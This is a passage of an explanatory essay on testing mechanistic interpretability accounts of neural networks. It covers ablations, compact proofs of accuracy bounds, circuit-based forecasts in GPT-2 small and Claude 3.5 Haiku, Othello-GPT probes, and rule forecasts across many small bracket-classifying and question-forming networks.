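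The choice of ablation also affected another of their tests. When they replaced the missing activity with activity from an altered sentence, removing either of the two GPT-2 small circuits did more damage than removing the entire model. This strange result disappeared when they used zeros instead.

These tests apply only to the list of edges, so a circuit could pass all of them even if its parts were labeled wrongly. To check the labels, researchers have to compare the steps of the explanation with the steps in the network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms for this comparison. One, *component equivalence*, requires each step of the explanation to introduce only a small error. Small errors can compound, so other axioms cover several steps together. One of these, *prefix replaceability*, concerns whether the opening steps of the explanation can replace those of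 the network.

The paper presents its axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. It also criticizes the usual score for matched interventions, the kind Méloux and colleagues used on their XOR networks, because that score does not directly measure whether the internal representations are equivalent. This may partly explain why two different algorithms could both get perfect scores on those networks.

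### Proving a minimum accuracy

Checking every input usually takes too long, but an explanation may supply a shortcut. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea on small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

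Each network has one layer with a single attention head. The researchers examined the weights of one network and concluded that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a second route from the last number straight to the output. Measurements on all 151 networks agreed with this account.

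They then turned the account into a proof with two parts. One part is a program C that takes a network's weights and computes a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every network M′ with this architecture,

C(M′) ≤ accuracy of M′

Running the program on a trained network therefore gives an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The explanation helps the researchers design the program, but the bound holds for all weights, including those the explanation does not fit. If the explanation is wrong, the program will tend to return a low number, perhaps 0, which is still a true lower bound.

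The simplest program needs no explanation. It runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the correct answers.

A shorter program relies on the head's output being a weighted mixture of what it copies from each number, so two distracting numbers together can do no more harm than the worse of them would alone. For the input 40, 12, 7, 25, the program checks simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value, such as 40, 12, 12, 25 and 40, 7, 7, 25. If the network gets all the simpler versions right, it must get the original right too. The number of cases grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the program assumes the least favorable order in each case.

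Even shorter programs use the finding that small numbers receive little attention. Such a program groups all the possible distracting numbers that are well below the largest, rather than trying each one, and assumes that the group does as much damage as its worst member could. This reduces the number of cases to something that grows with 64².

| Program | Approximate arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 networks) |
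|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst-case sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantee gets weaker because a shorter program relies on worst-case assumptions more often. In the last row, the program adds the worst cases of two parts of the network, even when both could occur only if the same input number had two different values. The explanation shows which quantities barely vary, so the researchers could do the sum more carefully and double the guarantee.

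The tightness of the guarantees also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. Some programs replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern that depends only on the size of each number. Among these programs, the guarantees tended to be tighter for networks whose actual tables were closer to that pattern.

A bound of this kind has the same severity as the class average. If a network's true accuracy were below 70%, a correct program could not return a lower bound of 70%. The bound's validity doesn't depend on when the researchers thought of the explanation or how many others they tried. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 programs. Picking the best of 102 experimental results would normally require a statistical correction, but each of these programs returns a valid lower bound, so the highest one is valid too.

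### Grading rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied this method to the conflicting explanations of networks that combine two group elements. Their program builds an idealized network that follows an explanation exactly. For each pair of elements, it calculates how far the correct answer leads the others in the idealized network, then the most that the real network could reduce this lead. If the lead is 10 and the real network could reduce it by at most 6, the real network's answer must be right. If the maximum reduction is 12, the program counts the answer as wrong, although it may well be right.

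They trained 100 networks on the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The coset explanation gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% for every network. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input, but it also gave a guarantee of 0% for roughly half the networks. Looking into these failures, they found that many of the networks departed from their explanation in ways they had not noticed. The average guarantee was 91.7% among the 55 networks with no such departure.

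Interventions were a less demanding test. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation by changing parts of a network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be correct, and the results still favored it. The explanation would have fit the intervention results even if it were false, which is Mayo's harmful kind of "no matter what".

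A guarantee of 0%, however, is only weak evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues accept that the coset explanation contains correct observations, and that some of their worst-case assumptions in turning it into a program may have been stronger than necessary.

### Inputs, labels and scale

Both methods give results only for inputs that someone has chosen. Shi and colleagues used the original experimental setup for each circuit, and they note that circuits are not robust to changes in it. The guarantees of Gross and colleagues assume that all sequences of four numbers are equally likely. They found that the head copies numbers below about 7 less dependably. Sequences containing only such numbers are about 0.01% of the total, so the network could get every one of them wrong without contradicting any of the bounds. The same proof technique works for other specified input distributions,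 but a mechanism that stays inactive on all the specified inputs would not affect the result.

A proved bound also establishes only how well the model performs, not whether every label in the explanation is true. Running the model on every input can guarantee 99.9% accuracy without any explanation, so a high guaranteed accuracy alone is not evidence for one. A proof that guarantees high accuracy with little computation is evidence, because such a proof is difficult to construct unless the explanation captures some real regularity in the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations obtained by other methods. But two explanations that suggest the same shortcut in the proof will get the same guarantee, even if they label the head differently.

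The main obstacle to using such proofs on larger networks is that worst-case errors multiply across matrices in sequence, and a language model has many more of these than the networks Gross and colleagues studied. In those networks, three matrices together determine most of the attention pattern. Replacing their product with a simple approximation caused little error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, making the guarantee useless.

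Progress since then has been gradual. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that add numbers the way hours add on a clock face. It extended formal proof to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a type of layer that the first study had left out and that earlier explanations of these networks had treated as a black box. Researchers still had to write each proof by hand.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to automate this step. A crosscoder is a separately trained tool that rewrites a network's activity across many layers as a combination of a few features, ideally ones that people can interpret. The paper gives a general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof, and its main experiments use a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The resulting bounds are useful within a single MLP layer but not for the whole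 model.

Much of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron, but the proof accounts for only the strongest one. In ordinary crosscoders, that feature accounted for only 30% of the combined strength of all the features acting on a neuron. The researchers raised this to 80% by penalizing the other features during training, but the crosscoders then reconstructed the network's activity about 20% less accurately. They say the procedure cannot yet be applied directly to frontier models.

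Other researchers aim for guarantees about circuits instead of whole models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) concerns provable guarantees for automatically discovered circuits. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that tests logical statements exhaustively, to check whether a small circuit makes the same decisions as a simple reference program on every input in a stated domain. When a circuit is too hard to encode, the solver checks a symbolic stand-in, so the guarantee applies to the circuit only as far as the stand-in matches it. The paper expressly does not attempt to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

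## Individual circuit accounts that forecast new behavior

Proofs and statistical tests cover only the inputs that someone has specified. Researchers can also use a circuit account to forecast what a network will do in cases they did not use to build the account. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) observe in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that interpretability researchers often predict the effects of interventions but rarely predict a model's outputs on unseen inputs. How much such a forecast supports an account depends on when the researchers committed to the forecast and on whether someone who knew nothing about the mechanism would have expected the same result.

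### Sentences that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues identified the indirect-object circuit using sentences in which only the wrong name appears twice. They proposed that GPT-2 small finds the right name by suppressing the repeated one, so repeating the right name as well should cause errors. They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name the higher probability in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23.

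Wang and colleagues ran a control to test whether any added sentence would confuse the model. When the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the model preferred the wrong name in only 0.4% of cases, slightly less often than with no added sentence.

Before they tested the passages, they had a reason to expect the model to do worse, but they forecast only the direction of the change, not its size. Other lines of reasoning also lead to forecasts about direction.

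| Basis for the forecast | "Mary" mentioned a second time | "John" mentioned a third time |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed procedure (strike out repeated names) | No preference | Right name, as before |
| Extrapolation from the original sentences | Right name, as before | Right name, as before |
| Extra sentences distract the model | More errors | More errors |
| The model favors the name it has seen less often | No preference | Right name, perhaps by a larger margin |
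| What happened | Wrong name in 23.4% of cases | Wrong name in 0.4% of cases |

The results are evidence against extrapolation and distraction, but they do not distinguish the proposed procedure from the simple rule that the model favors the less frequent name. Anyone could infer that rule from the original sentences without examining any attention heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these inputs without the circuit, given enough effort. The forecast therefore supports the claim that GPT-2 small uses repetition to choose a name, but adds little support for the claims about which heads do this and how.

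Nainani and colleagues later tested almost the same change and emphasized that the model still preferred the right name about 89% of the time, whereas Wang and colleagues had emphasized that it did much worse than usual. These descriptions are compatible. The error rate was about 11% in the later test and about 23% in the earlier one, both well above the usual 0.7% and well below the 50% expected from a model with no preference. The two rates may differ because the teams worded their passages differently.

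Whether the procedure or extrapolation came closer depends on the measure. The average logit difference would be about 0 if the model had no preference between the names, and about 3.5 if nothing had changed. Wang and colleagues' figure of 1.23 is closer to 0, but Nainani and colleagues' figure of 2.118 is closer to 3.5. By error rate, even the 23.4% is slightly closer to 0.7% than to 50%. Neither team said in advance which measure it would use to decide.

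The sentences in which "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice are more informative, because the frequency rule implies the model should prefer "John". The model still preferred "Mary" on average, so the rule is wrong, at least in this simple form. But the proposed procedure doesn't explain why the logit difference fell from 2.118 to 1.227, because it strikes out both names whether "Mary" appears twice or three times.

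It is unclear what the procedure implies for these sentences. Wang and colleagues described it as removing every repeated name, which leaves no answer. Nainani and colleagues interpreted it as suppressing the most repeated name, which would leave "John". The two readings give the same answer on the original sentences but not on these, so the verbal description does not provide a definite forecast.

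### Repairing the account

The isolated circuit outperformed the full model because Nainani and colleagues' ablation hid the second "Mary" from the circuit. They call this effect *S2 hacking*, after S2, their label for the second mention of the subject. For example, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

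S2 hacking explains the behavior of the isolated circuit but not that of GPT-2 small. To explain the full model, the researchers restored some of the paths that the ablation had cut. They got the best match for sentences with two mentions of "Mary" by adding ten connections that carry information from the second mention to the heads that detect repetition. For three mentions, they added another ten.

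| Sentences | Logit difference, full model | Original circuit alone | Enlarged circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Right name three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The enlarged circuit is far closer to the model than the original was when there are three mentions, but only slightly closer when there are two. With two mentions, the original circuit was too high by 0.60, and the enlarged one is too low by 0.50.

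This repair is largely an accommodation, because the researchers tried restoring paths from different words and kept those that made the circuit match the model most closely on these sentences. But they had much less freedom than a team that can add any connection. They used their diagnosis of S2 hacking to decide where to look, and the connections they added duplicate ones that the circuit already had for the second "John". Restoring paths from the first "Mary" made little difference, and restoring paths from other words made the match worse. Wang and colleagues had also noticed in 2022 that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in such passages, so part of the repair rests on an earlier observation.

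The sentences with three mentions could have tested a prediction if someone had first settled on the ten connections using only sentences with two mentions. The account would then have implied ten more connections for a third mention, and the good match would have been a successful prediction. Nainani and colleagues present the two searches side by side, so a reader cannot tell whether they used one to forecast the other.

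Even if the enlarged circuit detects that both names repeat, something must still make the model favor "Mary". The researchers found that the model did better when "Mary" came before "John" in the opening sentence, so they looked for a head that could be responsible. They chose one that attends mostly to whichever name came first over another that attends about equally to both. This part of the account fits a pattern they had already seen, but it also implies that disabling the head should shrink the advantage of naming "Mary" first. A successful test of that implication would be better evidence for the repair than the sentences that prompted it.

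### How a Claude model decides where to break a line

Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, limit the number of characters per line. A language model trained on them learns to predict a line break when the next word would not fit. This is hard because the model receives tokens without being told how many letters each contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does it.

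In one example, lines are limited to 50 characters. The current line has 42 and ends with "also called", and the next word should be "aluminum". With a space before it and a period after it, "aluminum" needs ten characters, so the model should break the line. In a matching example, the next word is "tin", which fits.

The model first keeps a count of the characters in the current line. Attention heads in its first two layers attend to the last line break and make a rough estimate from the number of tokens since then, at about four characters each. They then correct the estimate for tokens longer or shorter than average. The model stores the count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and nearby counts have nearby positions.

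Other heads, called *boundary heads*, compare the count with the length of earlier lines. Each responds most strongly at a particular distance from the edge. One gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so it is not enough on its own, but several together can distinguish all the distances that matter. Late in the network, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the next word, and makes a line break more likely if the word is too long to fit.

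Gurnee and colleagues developed this account mostly on ordinary prose rewrapped to line widths from 15 to 150 characters. They supported it with interventions on the same task. For example, replacing the stored count with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

### A visual illusion for a language model

The researchers looked for an input that would disrupt the count by examining the counting heads on a wider range of text. In git diffs, which record changes to computer code, the string "@@" marks the start of a changed passage. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended to "@@" instead. This makes sense in a git diff, where the text to be counted may well start at "@@", but it would be a mistake in ordinary prose.

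The account therefore implied that "@@" in the middle of prose should draw the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupt the model's estimate of its position in the line. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line. The heads did attend to it, and the insertion disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original passage.

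Gurnee and colleagues tested whether any nonsense string would have the same effect by inserting 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. Most moderately lowered the probability of a line break but usually left it as the model's top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, including "@@" and several other strings that programmers use as delimiters. Many of the strings with large effects also substantially changed the counting heads' attention.

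A correct forecast is stronger evidence for an account when someone without the account would be less likely to make it. Suppose that ten of the 180 strings cause a large disruption, and that someone who understands the counting heads has an 80% chance of naming one of them. A person choosing at random would have a chance of 10/180, or about 6%, so a success would favor the account over random guessing by a factor of about 14. But someone who knew nothing about the heads might still suspect that bits of code would confuse a model about the layout of prose. If half of all code-like strings are disruptive, this person would have a 50% chance of success by picking one, and the factor would drop to 1.6.

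The effect could also arise because a code delimiter leads the model to stop treating the document as wrapped prose, in which case it would stop predicting line breaks even if its count were perfect. Further experiments by Gurnee and colleagues count against this explanation. They gave the model an explicit choice between pieces of text of different lengths, a task with no line to break, and "@@" caused errors there too. When the text after the "@@" was longer than the alternative, the model picked the alternative as the shorter one, as we would expect if it started measuring at the "@@".

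The success mainly supports the account's claim that the counting heads measure from the last line break. The result would have been much the same if the network stored the count in a form other than a curve, or compared it with the line width differently.

A less famous forecast in the same study bears on those other parts. After finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there were more, because a single head's output was too simple to distinguish all the remaining distances. Finding several heads of one kind is not surprising by itself, since the indirect-object circuit also has several copies of most of its parts. But the researchers had also calculated from the weights that different heads should respond at different distances, which someone expecting only duplicates would not have predicted, and the heads' activity on real text matched the calculation.

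Gurnee and colleagues report that they first tried to understand the behavior by patching and by training *probes*, small models that estimate a quantity from a network's activity, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Even a probe that works can mislead. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activity, accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the character count, so someone might have concluded that the network stores the count along a straight line.

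Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers cannot repeat the internal measurements, but they can look for the same mechanism in other models. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* applies the line-wrapping setup to openly available models and reports features that respond most strongly around particular positions in a line, much as in Claude. This makes it more plausible that the representation is common, though "@@" might not cause errors in every model that has it.

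### Reading an Othello board

The forecast in the line-breaking study came from an account of one network, but researchers can also derive forecasts from a general hypothesis about how networks store information. A well-known case from 2023 concerns the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their activity. If the hypothesis is right, a linear probe should be able to read any concept a network represents.

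In the board game Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. A player who encloses a row of the opponent's discs flips them to their own color. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without seeing a board or being given the rules. Probes could still recover the state of the board from the model's activity, and changing this internal representation changed the moves it predicted.

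The probes that worked in that study were nonlinear. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty reached only about 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Anyone extrapolating from this would have expected other linear probes to do poorly too.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe worked nearly perfectly when it classified each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by its color.

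| Way of reading the board | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 37% |
| Most common state of each square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the first kind of linear probe failed. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's color c, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

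c = m × t

c equals m when black is about to move and −m when white is, so c is the product of m and t. A linear probe can only add multiples of m and t, and no such sum equals their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, so it can recover the color from a network that stores only m and t. The probe's success therefore shows that the network contains enough information to determine the color, but not that it stores the color directly.

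### How far the encoding was a fit

Nanda and colleagues write that the linear representation hypothesis has "real predictive power", and their result contradicted what earlier probes had suggested. But the hypothesis implied only that some linear encoding of the board exists, not which one. They arrived at "mine" and "yours" by studying the network after the more obvious encoding had failed. The paper does not report a forecast made before that search.

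Finding an accurate linear probe is weaker evidence for the hypothesis when researchers can try several encodings. Suppose a search has a 90% chance of finding such a probe if the hypothesis is true, and each encoding tried has a 5% chance of producing one if it is false. With a single attempt, success favors the hypothesis by a factor of 0.9/0.05 = 18. With up to two attempts, the factor is about 9, and with up to ten it is only about 2. Nanda says in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the core results took about 20 hours of work, which limits how long the search can have been but leaves time for more than two attempts.

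With no limit on the encoding, a researcher could probably defend the hypothesis against almost any failed probe by redefining the concept. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activity equals the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared.

The Othello encoding is much less contrived than that. Both players follow the same rules, so a network that predicts legal moves for both can treat them alike if it represents the pieces as "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues note that this is obvious only in hindsight. Still, a natural encoding with few adjustable details is less likely to succeed by accident than one built up piece by piece.

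Better evidence comes from experiments in which they used the encoding to change the model's predictions. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction to the network's activity at each layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. Measured against the altered board, the model averaged 2.723 errors per position without the added direction and 0.10 with it. This is about as good as the 0.12 achieved by the earlier, more complicated nonlinear method. In a similar test that erased a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

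These interventions could easily have failed, because a network may not use the information that a probe accurately reads from it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a single-layer version of Othello-GPT also had a linear representation of the board, but altering this representation showed that the model did not use it to choose its next move. A four-layer version with one head per layer did use it.

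In Worrall's terms, the probe's accuracy settled a detail that the hypothesis left open, and the interventions then tested the completed claim. The interventions' success supports the claim that Othello-GPT stores its board as "mine" and "yours". It gives weaker support to the general hypothesis about all networks, which would not have been refuted if this encoding had been wrong.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. This makes it less likely that the original network's board representation was a fluke, but a model can represent the board without storing it as directions for "mine" and "yours".

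### An expectation that failed

Nanda and colleagues also expected that if Othello-GPT uses its internal board to find legal moves, the correct board would appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. This usually held in the first half of the game, but from about move 30 the model increasingly often had the right set of legal moves before a probe could read the whole board.

They considered whether the test was too strict, since a player may not need to know every square. They tried requiring only 90% of the board, and then only the squares that made each legal move possible, but the same pattern remained.

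Nanda and colleagues then suggested that the network contains several circuits, including simpler ones that suffice for the end of the game, when most squares are full and more of the empty ones are legal moves. This explanation fits the surprising result, but it also has to fit the finding that altering the internal board still changed the model's moves late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the change. They therefore offered an alternative in which early layers make a quick guess and later layers refine it using the board. Both explanations fit the existing results, so choosing between them would require a new experiment.

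### Successes without a count of attempts

Readers usually learn about a forecast because it succeeded. A team that tries five ways of misleading a model and finds one that works may well describe only that one, with no intent to deceive, perhaps because the other four seem uninteresting.

The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose that each forecast succeeds with probability 0.8 if the account behind it is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, and that forecasts succeed or fail independently. A reader who sees one success in a paper could be in any of these positions:

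| What the reader knows | Probability if the account is right | Probability if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team made one forecast and it succeeded | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| The team made five forecasts and at least one succeeded | 0.9997 | 0.672 | 1.5 |
| The team made five forecasts and exactly one succeeded | 0.0064 | 0.4096 | 1/64 |

The published success is the same in all three cases. It is decent evidence for the account when taken as the only attempt, but if the reader knows that four other forecasts failed, the complete record is strong evidence against the account.

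Selection can also happen across teams. If 50 teams with wrong accounts each make one forecast that has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck, about ten will succeed. If only those ten publish, the literature will contain ten successful forecasts and no failures, even though every team was honest about its own work. Fixing forecasts before the test doesn't prevent this, because a team can fix its forecast in advance and still not publish when it fails.

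Li and colleagues describe forecasts of outputs on new inputs as rare. This may be because few researchers attempt them, or because many do and few get a result worth publishing. The published cases look the same either way, so the rarity is hard to interpret.

The studies of names, line breaks and Othello report some of their failures. Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected their circuit and the model very differently, Gurnee and colleagues described their false start, and Nanda and colleagues discussed the unexpected end games. These disclosures make it less likely that the teams hid a long series of failed forecasts, though none of them counted everything they tried.

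Some conclusions hold even if researchers report only their successes. If "@@" reliably disrupts Claude's line breaks, then an attention pattern did lead researchers to an input that misleads the model, however many other ideas they abandoned. One reproducible case shows that this can happen, but not how often a circuit account of similar quality would lead to a correct forecast. Someone deciding whether to trust the next account needs to know that rate.

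The 180 strings are more useful for that purpose than the "@@" example alone. For each string, the change in the counting heads' attention gives a reason to expect a large or small effect on the line break. Gurnee and colleagues compared the attention change with the actual effect across the whole set, including the many strings that had very little effect. Their comparison covers only one mechanism in one model, but it lets readers weigh the successes against the total number of strings tested.

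## Forecasts tested across many models and inputs

When researchers make many forecasts and score them all, readers learn how often the forecasts fail, which they can't learn from a single success like the "@@" forecast. If a method makes independent forecasts about 100 networks and gets 90 right, its long-run success rate is probably between about 84% and 96%.

A reader can also compare a set of scored forecasts with a *baseline*, a simpler way of making the same forecasts. If 90 of the 100 networks follow the same rule, someone who names that rule every time also gets 90 right without examining any network. If the networks were split evenly between two rules, naming one of them every time would get only 50 right, and 90 would be a good score.

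### Two rules for the same brackets

Li and colleagues made forecasts about 270 small transformers, the type of network that GPT-2 is. They trained each one to classify strings of round brackets as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the number of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string, and let n be its length. Two rules could explain the labels:

Counting rule: o(n) = c(n)

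Nesting rule: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

Under the nesting rule, as in mathematics, every closing bracket must close an earlier opening bracket. In the training strings, either both rules held or neither did, so a network could get every label right by following either rule.

The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 new strings for which the rules disagree, such as "))((())(". This string has four opening and four closing brackets, so it is true under the counting rule. It is false under the nesting rule because the running difference o(j) − c(j), which is −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, falls below zero at positions 1, 2, 3 and 7.

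All 270 networks classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly, but they differed on the new ones. The counting rule accepts every new string, and so did 66 of the networks. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, which is close to what the nesting rule does. The networks differed in their number of layers and attention heads, their random starting weights, the order of their training data, and their *weight decay*, a training setting that pushes weights toward zero. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule.

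### Forecasting the rule from attention

To forecast which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at where its heads attended at the end of ordinary strings. A position is a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In "))((())(", the violations are positions 1, 2, 3 and 7. Some heads gave every violation more attention than every other position, or gave every violation less. The researchers called a head *hierarchical* if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other positions.

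The forecast was that a network with at least one hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on the new strings. Li and colleagues scored it on the 180 networks with two or three layers, and counted a network as following the rule if it rejected more than half of the new strings. The rule was followed by 96% of the networks with a hierarchical head. But only 68% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head, so the forecast missed about a third of them. Earlier research had found that a transformer can balance brackets with nearly uniform attention, which may explain how these networks followed the rule without a hierarchical head.

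They also used different kinds of information to rank networks they had left out when fitting the forecasts. They scored each ranking by its AUROC, the probability that a random network that follows the nesting rule ranks above a random one that does not (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking).

| Basis for the forecast | Random networks left out | A whole training setup left out |
|---|---|---|
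| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the left-out networks had the same training setups as the others, the best forecast used nothing from inside the networks. It used only choices that the researchers had made before training, since these strongly influence which rule a network learns. But it was barely better than guessing for a combination of depth and weight decay that it had not been fitted to, and forecasts based on the attention patterns did much better there.

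The general statistics, such as how much attention fell on the last tenth of the string, did slightly better than hierarchical heads, although they do not refer to nesting. The attention patterns therefore contain useful information about the rule, but a forecaster can use it without understanding what the heads track.

Largely the same researchers had studied this kind of task before the larger study, so they had some idea of what to look for when they defined a hierarchical head, even though they left some networks out of the fit. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that attention patterns could predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs. The larger study's scores still show how widely the pattern holds.

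### A shortcut that ordinary strings did not reveal

Eighteen networks followed neither rule on the new strings. They accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. Li and colleagues call this the *first-symbol heuristic*.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | True | True | True |
| (()( | False | False | True |
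| ))((())( | True | False | False |
|)(() | True | False | True |

The first two strings are the kind used in training, and the last two are the new kind. The heuristic gives the right label for every true training string but only half of the false ones, so a network that relied on it in training would have been about 75% accurate. These 18 networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings, so they must have used something else there. They rejected about 55% of the new strings, which is the share that begins with a closing bracket.

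All 18 had a single layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a *vestigial circuit*, a mechanism that was useful early in training and the network later learned to suppress on ordinary strings but not on new ones. Many one-layer networks did seem to follow the heuristic before they settled on the counting rule. The absence of weight decay also fits this explanation, because weight decay tends to remove mechanisms that a network no longer needs. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the circuit from the networks' behavior and did not locate its parts.

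An account of one of these networks could perfectly describe how it handles ordinary strings and still leave out the mechanism that takes over on new ones. Testing a single new string might not reveal the omission. For example, a network that used the heuristic would reject "))((())(" and so appear to follow the nesting rule.

### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

Almost all the hierarchical heads were of two types. *Violation-detecting heads* always attend more to violations. *Sign-matching heads* attend to violations if the last position is a violation, and to non-violations otherwise. Every new string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last position is never a violation, and sign-matching heads attend to the non-violations.

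Networks with either type of head were more likely to follow the nesting rule. To test whether the heads helped, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the new strings, as we would expect if those heads help carry out the rule. But networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, so those heads had interfered with the rule even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it. The researchers got the same pattern when they altered one head at a time, and when they replaced each head's attention with its average.

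This result depends on grouping heads by their behavior on the new strings. The forecasts relied on behavior on ordinary strings, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favoring violations on the new ones. When Li and colleagues grouped heads by their behavior on ordinary strings, the ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The heads used for the forecasts may therefore support the rule more often than the main result suggests. Still, heads grouped by their behavior on the new strings also predicted the rule well, so a feature can predict a behavior while weakening it.

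Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching heads may be side effects of learning the nesting rule, or that they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Weight decay made these heads more common, so they are probably not leftovers like the first-symbol heuristic.

The ablation changed many networks' answers on the new strings but lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A network may have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar inputs. If so, an ablation that has no effect on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

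### The same approach with English questions

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues analyzed 79 small language models that turn English statements into questions. This requires moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. The models could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main clause's auxiliary, and both rules gave the same result in training. The rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

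This time, the forecast relied on heads that attend to the main auxiliary just before the model writes the question. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head in their first three layers, and 76% of these favored the main-clause rule. Of all the models that favored that rule, 85% had such a head.

These rates imply that 53 of the 79 models favored the main-clause rule, and that 45 of those 53 had the head. Forecasting the main-clause rule for every model would have been right 67% of the time. Forecasting it for models with the head, and the other rule for the rest, would have been right 72% of the time. Finding the head raises the odds that a model favors the main-clause rule by a factor of only about 1.6, because 54% of the other 26 models also had it. A ranking test on held-out models was more favorable, with an AUROC of 0.76.

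The overlap makes sense because the main auxiliary was always the first one in training sentences, so a head that attended to it could have belonged to a model that followed either rule. Disabling these heads changed the models' behavior on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads neither supported the rule nor suppressed it. The reversal in the bracket networks may therefore be unusual, and Li and colleagues describe it as a proof that such cases exist.

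### Which part of an account earns the credit

A forecast that networks with sign-matching heads will reject the new strings could succeed even if the heads do not cause the rejection. This could happen if learning the nesting rule tends to produce both the heads and the behavior. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, so holding the needle in place does not prevent the storm.

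The forecast is about equally likely to succeed whether the heads are part of the mechanism or merely accompany it, so its success does not show which is true. An ablation can show this, because disabling the heads should weaken the behavior only if they help produce it.

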